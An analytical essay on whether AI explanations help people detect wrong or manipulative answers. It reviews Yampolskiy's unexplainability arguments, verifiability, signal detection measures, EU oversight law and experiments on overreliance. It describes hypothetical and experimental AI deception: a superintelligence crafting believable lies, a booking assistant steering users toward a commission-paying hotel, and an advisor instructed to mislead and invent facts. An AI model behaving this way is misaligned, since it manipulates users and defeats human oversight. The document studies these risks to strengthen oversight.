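# Whether AI explanations in plain language help people detect wrong or manipulative answers

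## Why overseeing an AI is said to require understanding its answers

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that studies how to show people why a system produced a given output. In the 1970s this was fairly easy. MYCIN, a research program for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Neural networks have no such rules. They turn an input into an output through millions or billions of numerical weights, which are learned in training rather than written by engineers. Chatbots built on these networks will still explain any answer on request, in fluent everyday sentences. In this broad sense, an explanation is any text that comes with an answer and is meant to show why the answer is right or how the system reached it.

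The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that if people grow used to accepting an AI's answers without an explanation, they "would not be able to tell if it begins providing wrong or manipulative answers". On this view, people need to understand an AI's answers to oversee it. But most of the paper argues that such understanding may not be possible.

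### The argument from complexity

Yampolskiy's main example is a bank's mortgage system that feeds 100 facts about an applicant through a neural network and returns a yes or a no. An explanation that listed all 100 facts and all the network's weights would be exact but unusable. So the system reports only the one or two facts that counted most. The applicant can understand this explanation, but it is inaccurate because the other facts contributed too, and a decision based on the top two alone might have gone the other way. Yampolskiy uses the term "unexplainability" for the general result that, for certain decisions, no explanation can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible.

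Yampolskiy supports this with an argument from data compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the model and still keep everything relevant to the decision, which makes it a kind of lossless compression. Write the model and its data as a string of N bits. There are 2^N such strings and only 2^N − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten them all. This count shows that some strings resist compression, but not that any particular trained network is one of them, let alone any particular decision. Yampolskiy anticipates that a system might make only decisions it can explain, and replies that it would then sometimes pass over the best decision. Some users would gladly accept a worse decision in exchange for an explanation.

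Later work has put the idea on firmer ground. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function that stands in for the model, and measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Any stand-in simpler than the model must disagree with it on some input. (If the two agreed everywhere, the stand-in's program would be a shorter program for the model itself, which contradicts the definition.) Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in performance. They prove that, up to small terms,

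prediction error + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ complexity of the environment,

where prediction error is the expected logarithm of the model's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts text. In a complex environment, then, a model that predicts well can have a completely faithful explanation only if that explanation is very long.

"Completely faithful" is a strict standard, however, because in Suzuki and Wang's proof it means that the explanation would let someone compute the model's behaviour on every possible input. A person judging one answer doesn't need that. Rao also shows that an explanation that only has to hold for cases similar to a given one can be far simpler and still accurate for those cases, and Suzuki and Wang themselves recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. For the mortgage applicant,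 "With €4,000 less debt, the system would have approved the loan" can be exactly true and useful even though it leaves out the other 99 facts.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has come close to the same position. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment had rated the customer's credit too low. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the judgment, states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. According to NYU's commentary *Explaining Credit Scores*, the Court found neither a complex formula nor a detailed step-by-step account of the procedure sufficient, and suggested showing the customer how different data would have changed the score.

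Yampolskiy's companion claim, incomprehensibility, is that for certain decisions no human could completely understand a fully accurate explanation, even if the system provided one. His stronger reasons are practical. Human short-term memory holds about seven items, and an explanation may be too long for anyone to take in as a whole. An engineer could in principle rewrite any network as an enormous tree of "if" statements, but people would be able to read the tree without understanding it.

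Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof. He maps decisions to conjectures and explanations to proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. This argument is poor, and the practical reasons are sufficient without it. A system that has produced an answer did so in a finite number of steps, and those steps can be recorded even if some arithmetic truths have no proof. Yampolskiy also concedes that his mapping does not preserve the meaning of the decision.

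The last part of the argument is about deception. When a small child asks where babies come from, an adult may simplify (a seed and an egg), make up a story about a stork, or give an answer so technical that the child doesn't understand it but believes the question has been answered. Yampolskiy expects the gap between a superintelligent system and an adult to be at least as wide as the gap between an adult and a child. Such a system could tailor "highly believable lies" to a particular listener's abilities and habits. For the same reason, he doubts proposals to have people judge competing explanations from AI systems.

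These steps undercut Yampolskiy's closing sentence. If people can't understand the accurate explanations, and the ones they can understand may be lies, then demanding an explanation with every answer is hardly safer than never asking for one. Yampolskiy gives good reasons to worry about oversight, but almost none to think that plain-language explanations are the remedy. He also assumes that the way to judge an answer is to follow how the system reached it.

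### Checking an answer without following the system

One of Yampolskiy's own examples counts against that assumption. A chess program sacrifices its queen in what looks like a blunder. Yampolskiy writes that the program can justify the move by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. A player who knows only the rules of chess can test this by checking that the program's list has a continuation for each legal reply and that every line ends in mate. If so, the sacrifice is sound, however the program found it. The program may have searched millions of positions or relied on a pattern no grandmaster could put into words, and a different program may have worked out the mating lines afterwards.

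The amount of checking depends on how many legal replies the opponent has, though. If each of the opponent's 11 replies is the only legal one, there is one line to play through. If there are three legal replies each time, there are 3^11, or 177,147 lines. No player will get through that many, but a computer can, much as computers check some mathematical proofs. Many good sacrifices also don't force mate, and instead lead to a position that strong players simply judge to be better. These cases support a narrower version of Yampolskiy's point about length, which is that a correct answer can have a sound justification that its reader cannot work through, or no compact justification at all.

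Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer, and that faithfulness to the AI's actual reasoning is largely irrelevant. Their standard example is a maze in which the AI answers that a route to the exit exists and highlights one as its explanation. Finding a route can take an exhaustive search, but checking one only requires tracing it. Even here, the explanation makes it easier to confirm that a route exists than to rule one out. If the highlighted route runs through a wall, the explanation is wrong, but another route may still exist. If the AI answers that there is no way out, it has no route to highlight.

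Fok and Weld reviewed 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies and recorded whether people working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. By their classification, the explanations allowed people to verify the AI's answer in five tasks, and the team did better in all five. It failed to do so in 21 of the other 24. In the remaining three, the team did better, but so did people who saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence score. However, Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves after the results were published, and they accept that verifiability is a matter of degree, so their tally is better read as a summary of the theory than as a test of it.

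Mortgage lending is among the tasks where explanations help least, because nobody can verify on the day of the application that a borrower will repay. From a list of the facts that influenced the network, a loan officer can learn something about the network but little about whether the borrower will repay over the next twenty years.

Much of the disagreement about explanations goes away once people specify what a given explanation is supposed to do. Suppose a neural network refuses a loan and explains, "Your debts take up 45% of your income, and the limit is 40%." This explanation may show the cause of the refusal, and it is faithful if debt really did cause the network to refuse. It may give the applicant a step to check, because she can work out the percentage from her payslips and look up the bank's limit. It may also persuade her to drop the matter, which only requires the explanation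 to be plausible.

An explanation can easily serve one of these functions without serving the others. The percentage can be correct even if the network actually reacted to the applicant's postcode. A faithful report that the network gave weight to an odd combination of 30 facts would give her nothing to check. People also give explanations that persuade without being faithful. Yampolskiy points to experiments on split-brain patients, who make up reasons for actions they have already taken. Such reasons can convince everyone present, including the speaker, even though they had nothing to do with the action. His impossibility arguments concern faithful explanations, while Fok and Weld's theory concerns checkable ones. Persuading is the easiest thing for an explanation to do, because it requires neither a true cause nor a checkable step.

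### Wrong answers and manipulative answers

Yampolskiy groups "wrong or manipulative" answers together, as if one safeguard would work against both. A wrong answer is false or fails to solve the problem. For example, an assistant might say the last train home leaves at 23:40 when it leaves at 22:40.

A manipulative answer steers the reader's beliefs or choices by bypassing their judgment, and it can do so using only true statements. For example, a traveller asks a booking site's assistant which of two hotels to choose. The assistant recommends the one that pays the site a higher commission, accurately adds that only two rooms remain and that eleven people are looking at them, and leaves out the other hotel's better reviews. The reply pressures the traveller to book quickly instead of giving them the comparison they asked for.

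A reader can catch the mistake about the train by checking the timetable. In the hotel case, a traveller who checked every sentence would find no error and might well trust the reply more afterwards. To detect the manipulation, the traveller would need to know that a commission caused the recommendation, which is what a site selling rooms has most reason to leave out of the explanation. Checkable steps are therefore a good defence against wrong answers but a doubtful one against manipulation. A faithful account of the cause would help more against manipulation, if the reader could tell that it was faithful. An answer can also be manipulative without being wrong, since the recommended hotel may happen to be the better one. Evidence that explanations help people catch wrong answers therefore does not by itself show that they help people detect manipulation.

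### Measuring whether an explanation helps

Suppose researchers show people a set of AI answers, some right and some wrong, and have them accept or reject each one. The correct acceptance rate is the share of right answers that people accept. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that people accept, and it measures overreliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that correctly accept a right answer or reject a wrong one. False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

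A hypothetical explanation might raise the share of correct answers that people accept from 60% to 80%, and the share of wrong answers they accept from 40% to 60%. Its effect on 1,000 answers would depend heavily on how many of them are correct.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance rate | 60% | 80% |
| False acceptance rate | 40% | 60% |
| **500 right, 500 wrong:** accuracy | 60% | 60% |
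| Wrong answers accepted | 200 | 300 |
| False trust | 40% | 43% |
| **950 right, 50 wrong:** accuracy | 60% | 78% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 30 |
| False trust | 3.4% | 3.8% |

When half of the 1,000 answers are right, accuracy stays at 60%, because people accept 100 more right answers and 100 more wrong ones. When 950 are right, accuracy rises to 78%, even though people accept 30 wrong answers instead of 20. Readers behave the same way in both cases, and only the mix of answers differs. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would score 95% on the second set.

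In an experiment with a mostly reliable AI, explanations can improve people's decisions just by making them agree with the AI more often. Fok and Weld suspect this happened in one group of earlier studies, where the AI far outperformed the people and explanations raised the joint score, but never above the AI's own. In the model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a general tendency to accept advice likewise improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person.

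More agreement with the AI can be worthwhile. In the second set, people gain 190 right answers but also 10 extra wrong ones, which is fine for film trivia and possibly terrible for drug doses. It is a worse result for an overseer, whose job is to catch the errors. False trust also matters, since it measures how risky the answers users accept are. But it depends on how often the AI errs, so it is a bad figure to compare across experiments and very different from the false acceptance rate (3.8% against 60% in the last column).

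The remaining measure is discrimination, or how well a person separates right answers from wrong ones, as opposed to accepting more or fewer of both. The simplest version is the gap between the two acceptance rates. Here it is 20 percentage points with the explanation and 20 without it. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, offers a finer version with two quantities. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models in the role of overseer, describes sensitivity (d′) as how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer, and the criterion (c) as where the overseer draws the line between them. With z for the function that converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve,

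d′ = z(correct acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

c = −½ × [z(correct acceptance rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

In the invented example, d′ rises slightly, from 0.51 to 0.59, but only because of the shape of the curve, since the raw gap is unchanged. The criterion falls from 0 to −0.55, a large shift towards accepting. (*Beyond Accuracy* counts a caught error as a success, so there a negative criterion means a leaning towards rejection.) The explanation's effect was almost entirely to make people more willing to accept answers. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly criticises evaluations of decision aids because accuracy and agreement figures can hide a change in how much evidence people require before they accept.

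### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, education and credit assessment. The current wording, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand their capacities and limitations and interpret their output correctly. Those people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much, and to override the output or stop the system.

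None of these rules applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Credit assessment is in the stand-alone group, which was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review notes. A privately used system that is on the market before its start date is covered only if its design later changes significantly.

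Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but it sets no numerical threshold. A bank could give its loan officers a readable explanation for every score and warn them about automation bias, and they might still accept 60% of the wrong scores. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task. Under that approach, regulators would also have to ask for the false acceptance rate.

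## People who follow an assistant's wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people solved short reasoning puzzles, most of them with a chatbot to consult. About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and in the first experiment people who consulted it accepted 80% of the wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out.

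The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Shaw and Nave used seven questions of this kind, reworded so that people couldn't remember the answers.

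A chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared next to each question. Hidden instructions, chosen at random for each question, made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. Participants could question it further, ignore it, or type in any answer.

Both kinds of answer came with a short rationale in plain language, so the experiments don't test Yampolskiy's claim about people who grow used to answers without explanations. They are more relevant to his remedy, since people usually accepted the wrong answers even with a rationale for each one. Nobody received answers without a rationale, so we can't tell whether the rationales made people more or less willing to accept the answers.

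### How much harm the wrong answers did

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot, which they did on a little over half the questions. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. In signal detection terms, they had a slight ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′ of about 0.6) and a strong tendency to accept both (criterion of about −1.1).

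However, the 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Many people would have given the same wrong answer without it, and someone who had already settled on 10 cents before the chatbot gave that answer still counts as having followed it. People also chose when to consult the chatbot, and may have done so on the questions they found hardest.

A fairer measure is accuracy over all the questions, including those where people didn't use the chatbot. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Because right and wrong answers were about equally common, having the chatbot raised average accuracy slightly, to about 51%. If people responded to every assistant the same way, they would do as well with one that was right only 36% of the time as they did alone. That is good for someone who just wants more correct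 answers, but not for an overseer.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, and their confidence did not fall significantly when it happened to give them more wrong answers.

The word "surrender" is stronger than Shaw and Nave's data justify. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of experiments on AI errors, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, and note that most researchers measure only reliance. Shaw and Nave also measured only reliance, so people who studied the rationale and found it convincing cannot be told apart in their data from people who copied the answer without reading the rationale, though both missed an error that a few seconds of arithmetic would have exposed.

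### What money and feedback changed

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after every question whether they had got it right. The other participants got no such rewards or feedback.

| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot's right answers | 87.6% | 92.2% |
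| Followed its wrong answers | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Accuracy working alone | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People given monetary rewards and feedback got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, and d′ rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. They also became much better at the puzzles without help, so wrong answers could lower their accuracy further. When the chatbot was wrong, their accuracy was 19 percentage points lower than when they worked alone, compared with 12 points lower for people without rewards or feedback. Shaw and Nave always gave the rewards and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

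In the second experiment, time pressure had little effect on how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers. Those who consulted it followed 72% of its wrong answers with a 30-second limit and 75% without one. The limit did lower accuracy when people answered without the chatbot, from 47% to 33%.

In the first experiment, participants who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and followed more of its wrong answers, while those who did better on a two-minute intelligence test followed fewer. People who enjoy effortful thinking (a trait psychologists call need for cognition) opened the chat less often, but they were not reliably better at rejecting a wrong answer once they had seen it. These are correlations, so they don't show that lowering someone's trust would make them better at spotting errors.

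### An assistant that is always wrong

People have little chance to learn how reliable an assistant is from seven puzzles, especially when its errors are random. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, made the pattern much easier to spot. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first four conversations, the advisor always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer.

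The table gives the share of people who switched to the advisor's answer on the fifth question. The first row combines two experiments with students, in which that question was one they felt unsure about and the advisor was right about half the time. The other rows come from a third experiment with 420 students, in which the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the advisor was always wrong.

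| | Feedback, advisor right so far | Feedback, advisor wrong so far | No feedback, advisor right so far | No feedback, advisor wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, person unsure | 95% | 61% | 90% | 89% |
| Conversation, person confident and correct | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |
| Bare hint, person confident and correct | 25% | 6% | 19% | 16% |

Trust falls with experience, but only if someone tells people the correct answers. In the first experiment, where everyone got feedback, 56% of the people who disagreed with the always-wrong advisor switched to its answer in the first conversation, and 35% did in the fourth. On the fifth question, where people were unsure, 61% still switched. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference.

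People's opinions of the advisor changed more than their behaviour. Participants who got feedback rated the always-wrong advisor 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most still took its advice on the last question. In the second experiment, where nobody got feedback, people noticed that the always-wrong advisor made more errors than the always-right one but were just as willing to follow it.

Instead of having a conversation, some participants saw a bare hint, a single line naming an answer as correct. This was the closest thing in these experiments to an unexplained answer. Hearing the advisor's case made people much easier to mislead. Overall, 42% of those who had a conversation gave up a confident, correct answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only a hint.

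Conversation also made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the earlier questions, among people who disagreed with the advisor and got no feedback, 81% switched when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. With bare hints, the figures were 25% and 32%, so conversation raised acceptance of right answers by 56 points and of wrong answers by 16. However, Jones and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance. Conversation also let people challenge the advisor as well as hear its reasons, and it sometimes gave up a false position when challenged.

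The advantage of true answers also depended on how confident people were initially. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that true answers were about 17 points more persuasive than false ones for people who started out 90% confident, but only about one point more for those who started out 50% confident. That is unfortunate, because people usually consult an assistant about things they are unsure of. Confidence was also a poor guide to knowledge, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

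This advisor was also manipulative, in that it was instructed to persuade as effectively as possible and allowed to invent facts. Feedback showed participants that the always-wrong advisor was often wrong, but not whether its errors were deliberate. When Jones and colleagues asked these participants whether it had made mistakes or was following instructions to mislead, they rated the two almost equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7).

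### Doctors and planted errors

Doctors have more reason to try hard than students answering physics questions for course credit, because they have training and a professional duty to get the answer right. A randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether this protects them from following an assistant's wrong answers. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions. One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant mistakes. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, specified that the people grading the diagnoses would not know which group a physician was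 in.

About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the chatbot, and those who received the planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though they had taken the course. But both groups had a chatbot, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice and doesn't show whether the physicians with bad advice did worse than they would have without a chatbot.

Wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced people, though less often than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

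A mostly accurate assistant can improve people's overall results even if they follow some of its wrong answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physicians were right on their own and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 65% of the time. They did so 35% of the time when the wrong advice included a supporting citation and 92% of the time when it didn't.

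*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial of a referral chatbot in real clinics, provides more reassuring evidence. It found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help and those of physicians who didn't, which suggests that the physicians weren't copying its assessments. However, the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as the physicians. Because there were no known errors in the chatbot's advice, the comparison can't measure how many errors the physicians would have caught.

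### Thinking before seeing the answer

One proposed defence is a "cognitive forcing function", a step that interrupts quick acceptance of the AI's answer, for example by asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested such steps on decisions about nutrition, where some of the AI's suggestions were wrong.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that committing to an answer before talking to the advisor isn't enough by itself. Every participant did this, and many of those who were unsure abandoned their answer. Thinking first probably helps most when it leaves a person with good reasons for their answer. Someone who is still unsure afterward has little basis for resisting a fluent argument. Because every participant answered first, the experiments can't show how much worse they would have done otherwise.

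A general warning is even easier to add, but seems to help less. Jones and colleagues told participants that the advisor might be wrong and that they should think critically. In the research Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail worked better, improving their checking in three kinds of task. This makes sense, because a warning that applies equally to every answer doesn't help people decide which ones to check.

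### Whether people grow accustomed to accepting

Within a single session, people seem to trust an AI advisor before the habit that worries Yampolskiy has had time to form. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, with adults recruited online, 83% of the people who disagreed with an AI advisor in the first conversation were persuaded by it, compared with 50% for human advisors. After the AI had given four correct answers, the figure was 90%, which was not a statistically significant increase. Trust started high and changed mainly when feedback showed that the advisor had been wrong.

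But few people in a laboratory study are using a chatbot for the first time. Jones and colleagues cite a figure of more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users. Participants may have trusted the assistant out of habit, after months of mostly useful answers, or simply because people respond that way to fluent and knowledgeable text. An experiment that observes participants only in the laboratory can't separate these explanations.

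People may be more likely to follow an assistant's wrong answer when they know its earlier answers were right. After an advisor had given four right answers, 67% of people who were confident and correct gave up their own answer on its advice if feedback had confirmed its record, compared with 38% if there had been no feedback. Each group had only about fifty people. Dratsch and colleagues also showed the radiologists ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, to establish the system's credibility. All the radiologists saw the same ten, so we can't tell how much those suggestions contributed to their errors.

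Feedback can therefore raise trust as well as lower it, and outside the laboratory it often comes late or not at all, as in mortgage lending. A bank could provide some feedback by planting known errors in its loan officers' work and revealing them afterwards, which would also let it measure the false acceptance rate.

These experiments support the part of Yampolskiy's claim about missing explanations less than the part about habit. People were least likely to follow a wrong answer when it came as a hint without an explanation. But that result covers only five questions, and someone who gets hundreds of unexplained, mostly correct answers at work might well stop questioning them. To find out, researchers would have to give one group explained answers and another group unexplained answers for weeks or months, then compare how many planted errors each group accepted.

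Long use of AI may also weaken people's ability to do the task themselves. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who perform colonoscopies as evidence that repeated reliance on AI can make people perform worse without it. The study was observational, so something else may have changed over the same period. Losing skill is also different from becoming more willing to accept wrong answers, but the two could reinforce each other, since a doctor who has become worse at finding growths unaided is less likely to notice one that the AI missed.

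## Exam problems that the reader cannot solve

Readers can check a chatbot's answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle in a few seconds, but when they couldn't have answered a question themselves, they may have only the explanation to judge by. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this with problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. High-school graduates judged whether each of an AI's answers to eight problems was correct. Half of the answers were wrong.

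The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which means that it writes a long intermediate text (a reasoning trace) before it answers. There were about 25 people in each of five conditions. One group saw only the answers, and each of the other groups also saw one kind of explanation:

- the reasoning trace itself
- a summary of the trace, written by another model in under 250 words
- a post-hoc explanation, for which a model received the problem and R1's answer and had to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong
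- a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong

Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgment, for about 20 minutes' work.

Palod and colleagues wanted readers who could follow an explanation but not verify the answer. An engineer would solve the problem and compare results, so the explanation would hardly matter. Someone who had never studied algebra couldn't follow it. A high-school graduate knows what an equation or an electric current is and can read a solution line by line, but usually can't solve problems at this level. According to Fok and Weld's theory, explanations shouldn't improve such a reader's decisions, because they don't let the reader verify the answer. If explanations still change which answers these readers accept, the explanations may be persuasive, or they may contain some clue to whether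 the answer is right.

### How an explanation of a wrong answer reads

The example in the appendix to Palod and colleagues' paper, an integral that R1 solved correctly, shows how much the explanations differ. In the trace, R1 works through every step and, after writing "But wait: Is that property always valid?", checks the property. The summary leaves out most of this and introduces the key result with "After performing the necessary calculations, we find". The half of the two-sided explanation that argues against the answer lists mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of ½, but identifies none that R1 made.

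For a wrong answer, there are good examples in the collection from which the problems came. Arora, Singh and Mausam (2023), in *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?*, gathered 515 problems from the exam and printed some of GPT-4's faulty solutions in full. One problem asks how many values of x between 0 and 1 satisfy

∫₀ˣ t²/(1 + t⁴) dt = 2x − 1.

GPT-4's solution goes as follows:

1. Differentiate both sides "to get rid of the integral", which gives x²/(1 + x⁴) = 2.
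2. Rearrange, and write y for x², which gives 2y² − y + 1 = 0.
3. The discriminant of this quadratic is −7, so it has no real roots. The answer is therefore 0.

The correct answer is 1. As x goes from 0 to 1, the left side starts at 0 and never exceeds 0.5, while the right side rises from −1 to 1. The two sides must be equal somewhere in between, and only once, because the right side always rises faster.

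GPT-4's mistake is in the first step, where it differentiates both sides of the equation. Two expressions can be equal at a point without having the same slope there. For example, differentiating both sides of x = 3 gives 1 = 0, which would "prove" that x = 3 has no solution. But differentiating to remove an integral is a standard technique, GPT-4 correctly names the theorem that gives the derivative of the left side, and the later steps don't contradict the first.

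The second step also contains a small slip that Arora and colleagues don't mark. The quadratic should be 2y² − y + 2 = 0, but the slip is harmless because the discriminant is −15 and there are still no real roots. A conscientious high-school graduate who redid the algebra would find this slip and could easily miss the mistake that made the answer wrong.

A faulty explanation doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, either. In a sample of 100 problems, Arora and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 27 correctly, but its reasoning was sound in only 20 of those. When they asked GPT-4 to check its own solutions, it found no error in 46 of the 80 that contained one. GPT-4 was much weaker than R1, so R1's mistakes are probably harder to spot.

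### What readers accepted

The table shows how often people accepted R1's answers in each condition, with the gap between the two acceptance rates in percentage points.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
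| One-sided post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because both make people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. They add that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues' own figures don't support most of these claims. The one-sided post-hoc explanation did raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but by 14 points for right answers and only 4 for wrong ones. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones, so the gap between the two rates was as large as with the two-sided explanation. Palod and colleagues also say that only the two-sided explanation led people to accept more right answers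 and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation, but the summary did too. They say that only the two-sided explanation brought false trust below the level without an explanation, but false trust was lower in every other condition than when people saw only the answer.

People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) was about 0.16 when they saw only the answer, 0.57 with the trace and 0.54 with the two-sided explanation. The main difference between the two kinds of explanation was that the trace made people more willing to accept an answer. The criterion, which is lower when people accept more readily, was about −0.39 with the trace and −0.19 with the two-sided explanation, which is almost the same as with no explanation. An overseer who mainly wants to catch errors would therefore prefer the two-sided explanation, although readers who had it still accepted 47% of the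 wrong answers.

These differences are also uncertain. Each condition had only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two conditions is about 7 points. The two-sided explanation lowered false acceptance by 7.3 points compared with the answer alone, which is about one standard error and could easily be chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person made four of these judgments and some people accept almost everything. In addition, four of the eight problems were the same for every participant, and R1 had got two of those wrong, so about half of all the judgments of wrong answers concern the same two problems.

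Palod and colleagues also ran regressions that allow for differences between people and between problems. In these regressions, people accepted significantly more wrong answers with the one-sided explanation than with the two-sided one (p = 0.017), and were significantly less accurate with the answer alone than with the two-sided explanation (p = 0.032). But these were the only two significant results among twelve comparisons of accuracy and acceptance, and for both, a simpler analysis in the same appendix gives a 95% interval that includes zero difference. The results only suggest that two-sided explanations work better, and a larger experiment to test this would be worthwhile.

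An older and much larger study better supports the claim that explanations persuade people regardless of correctness. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran experiments with 1,626 people, who either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the people. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right, and did not significantly improve overall accuracy compared with showing the AI's confidence score. For the law school questions, the explanations were plain-language arguments of up to two sentences, which the researchers supplied for both right and wrong AI answers.

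Book reviews were an exception, because highlighting the words behind the AI's recommendation raised people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes in this task and learned to rely on it less. They also tried explaining the AI's two most likely answers instead of only the top one, which is similar to a two-sided explanation, but this did not significantly change overall accuracy.

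### Familiarity with the problem

Before seeing R1's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might be able to find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. The table gives the share of their judgments that were correct.

| | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
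| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided post-hoc explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the answer did well without an explanation. The percentages in that column imply only 11 to 35 judgments per condition, so the lower figures for the trace and the two-sided explanation are weak evidence that explanations confused them.

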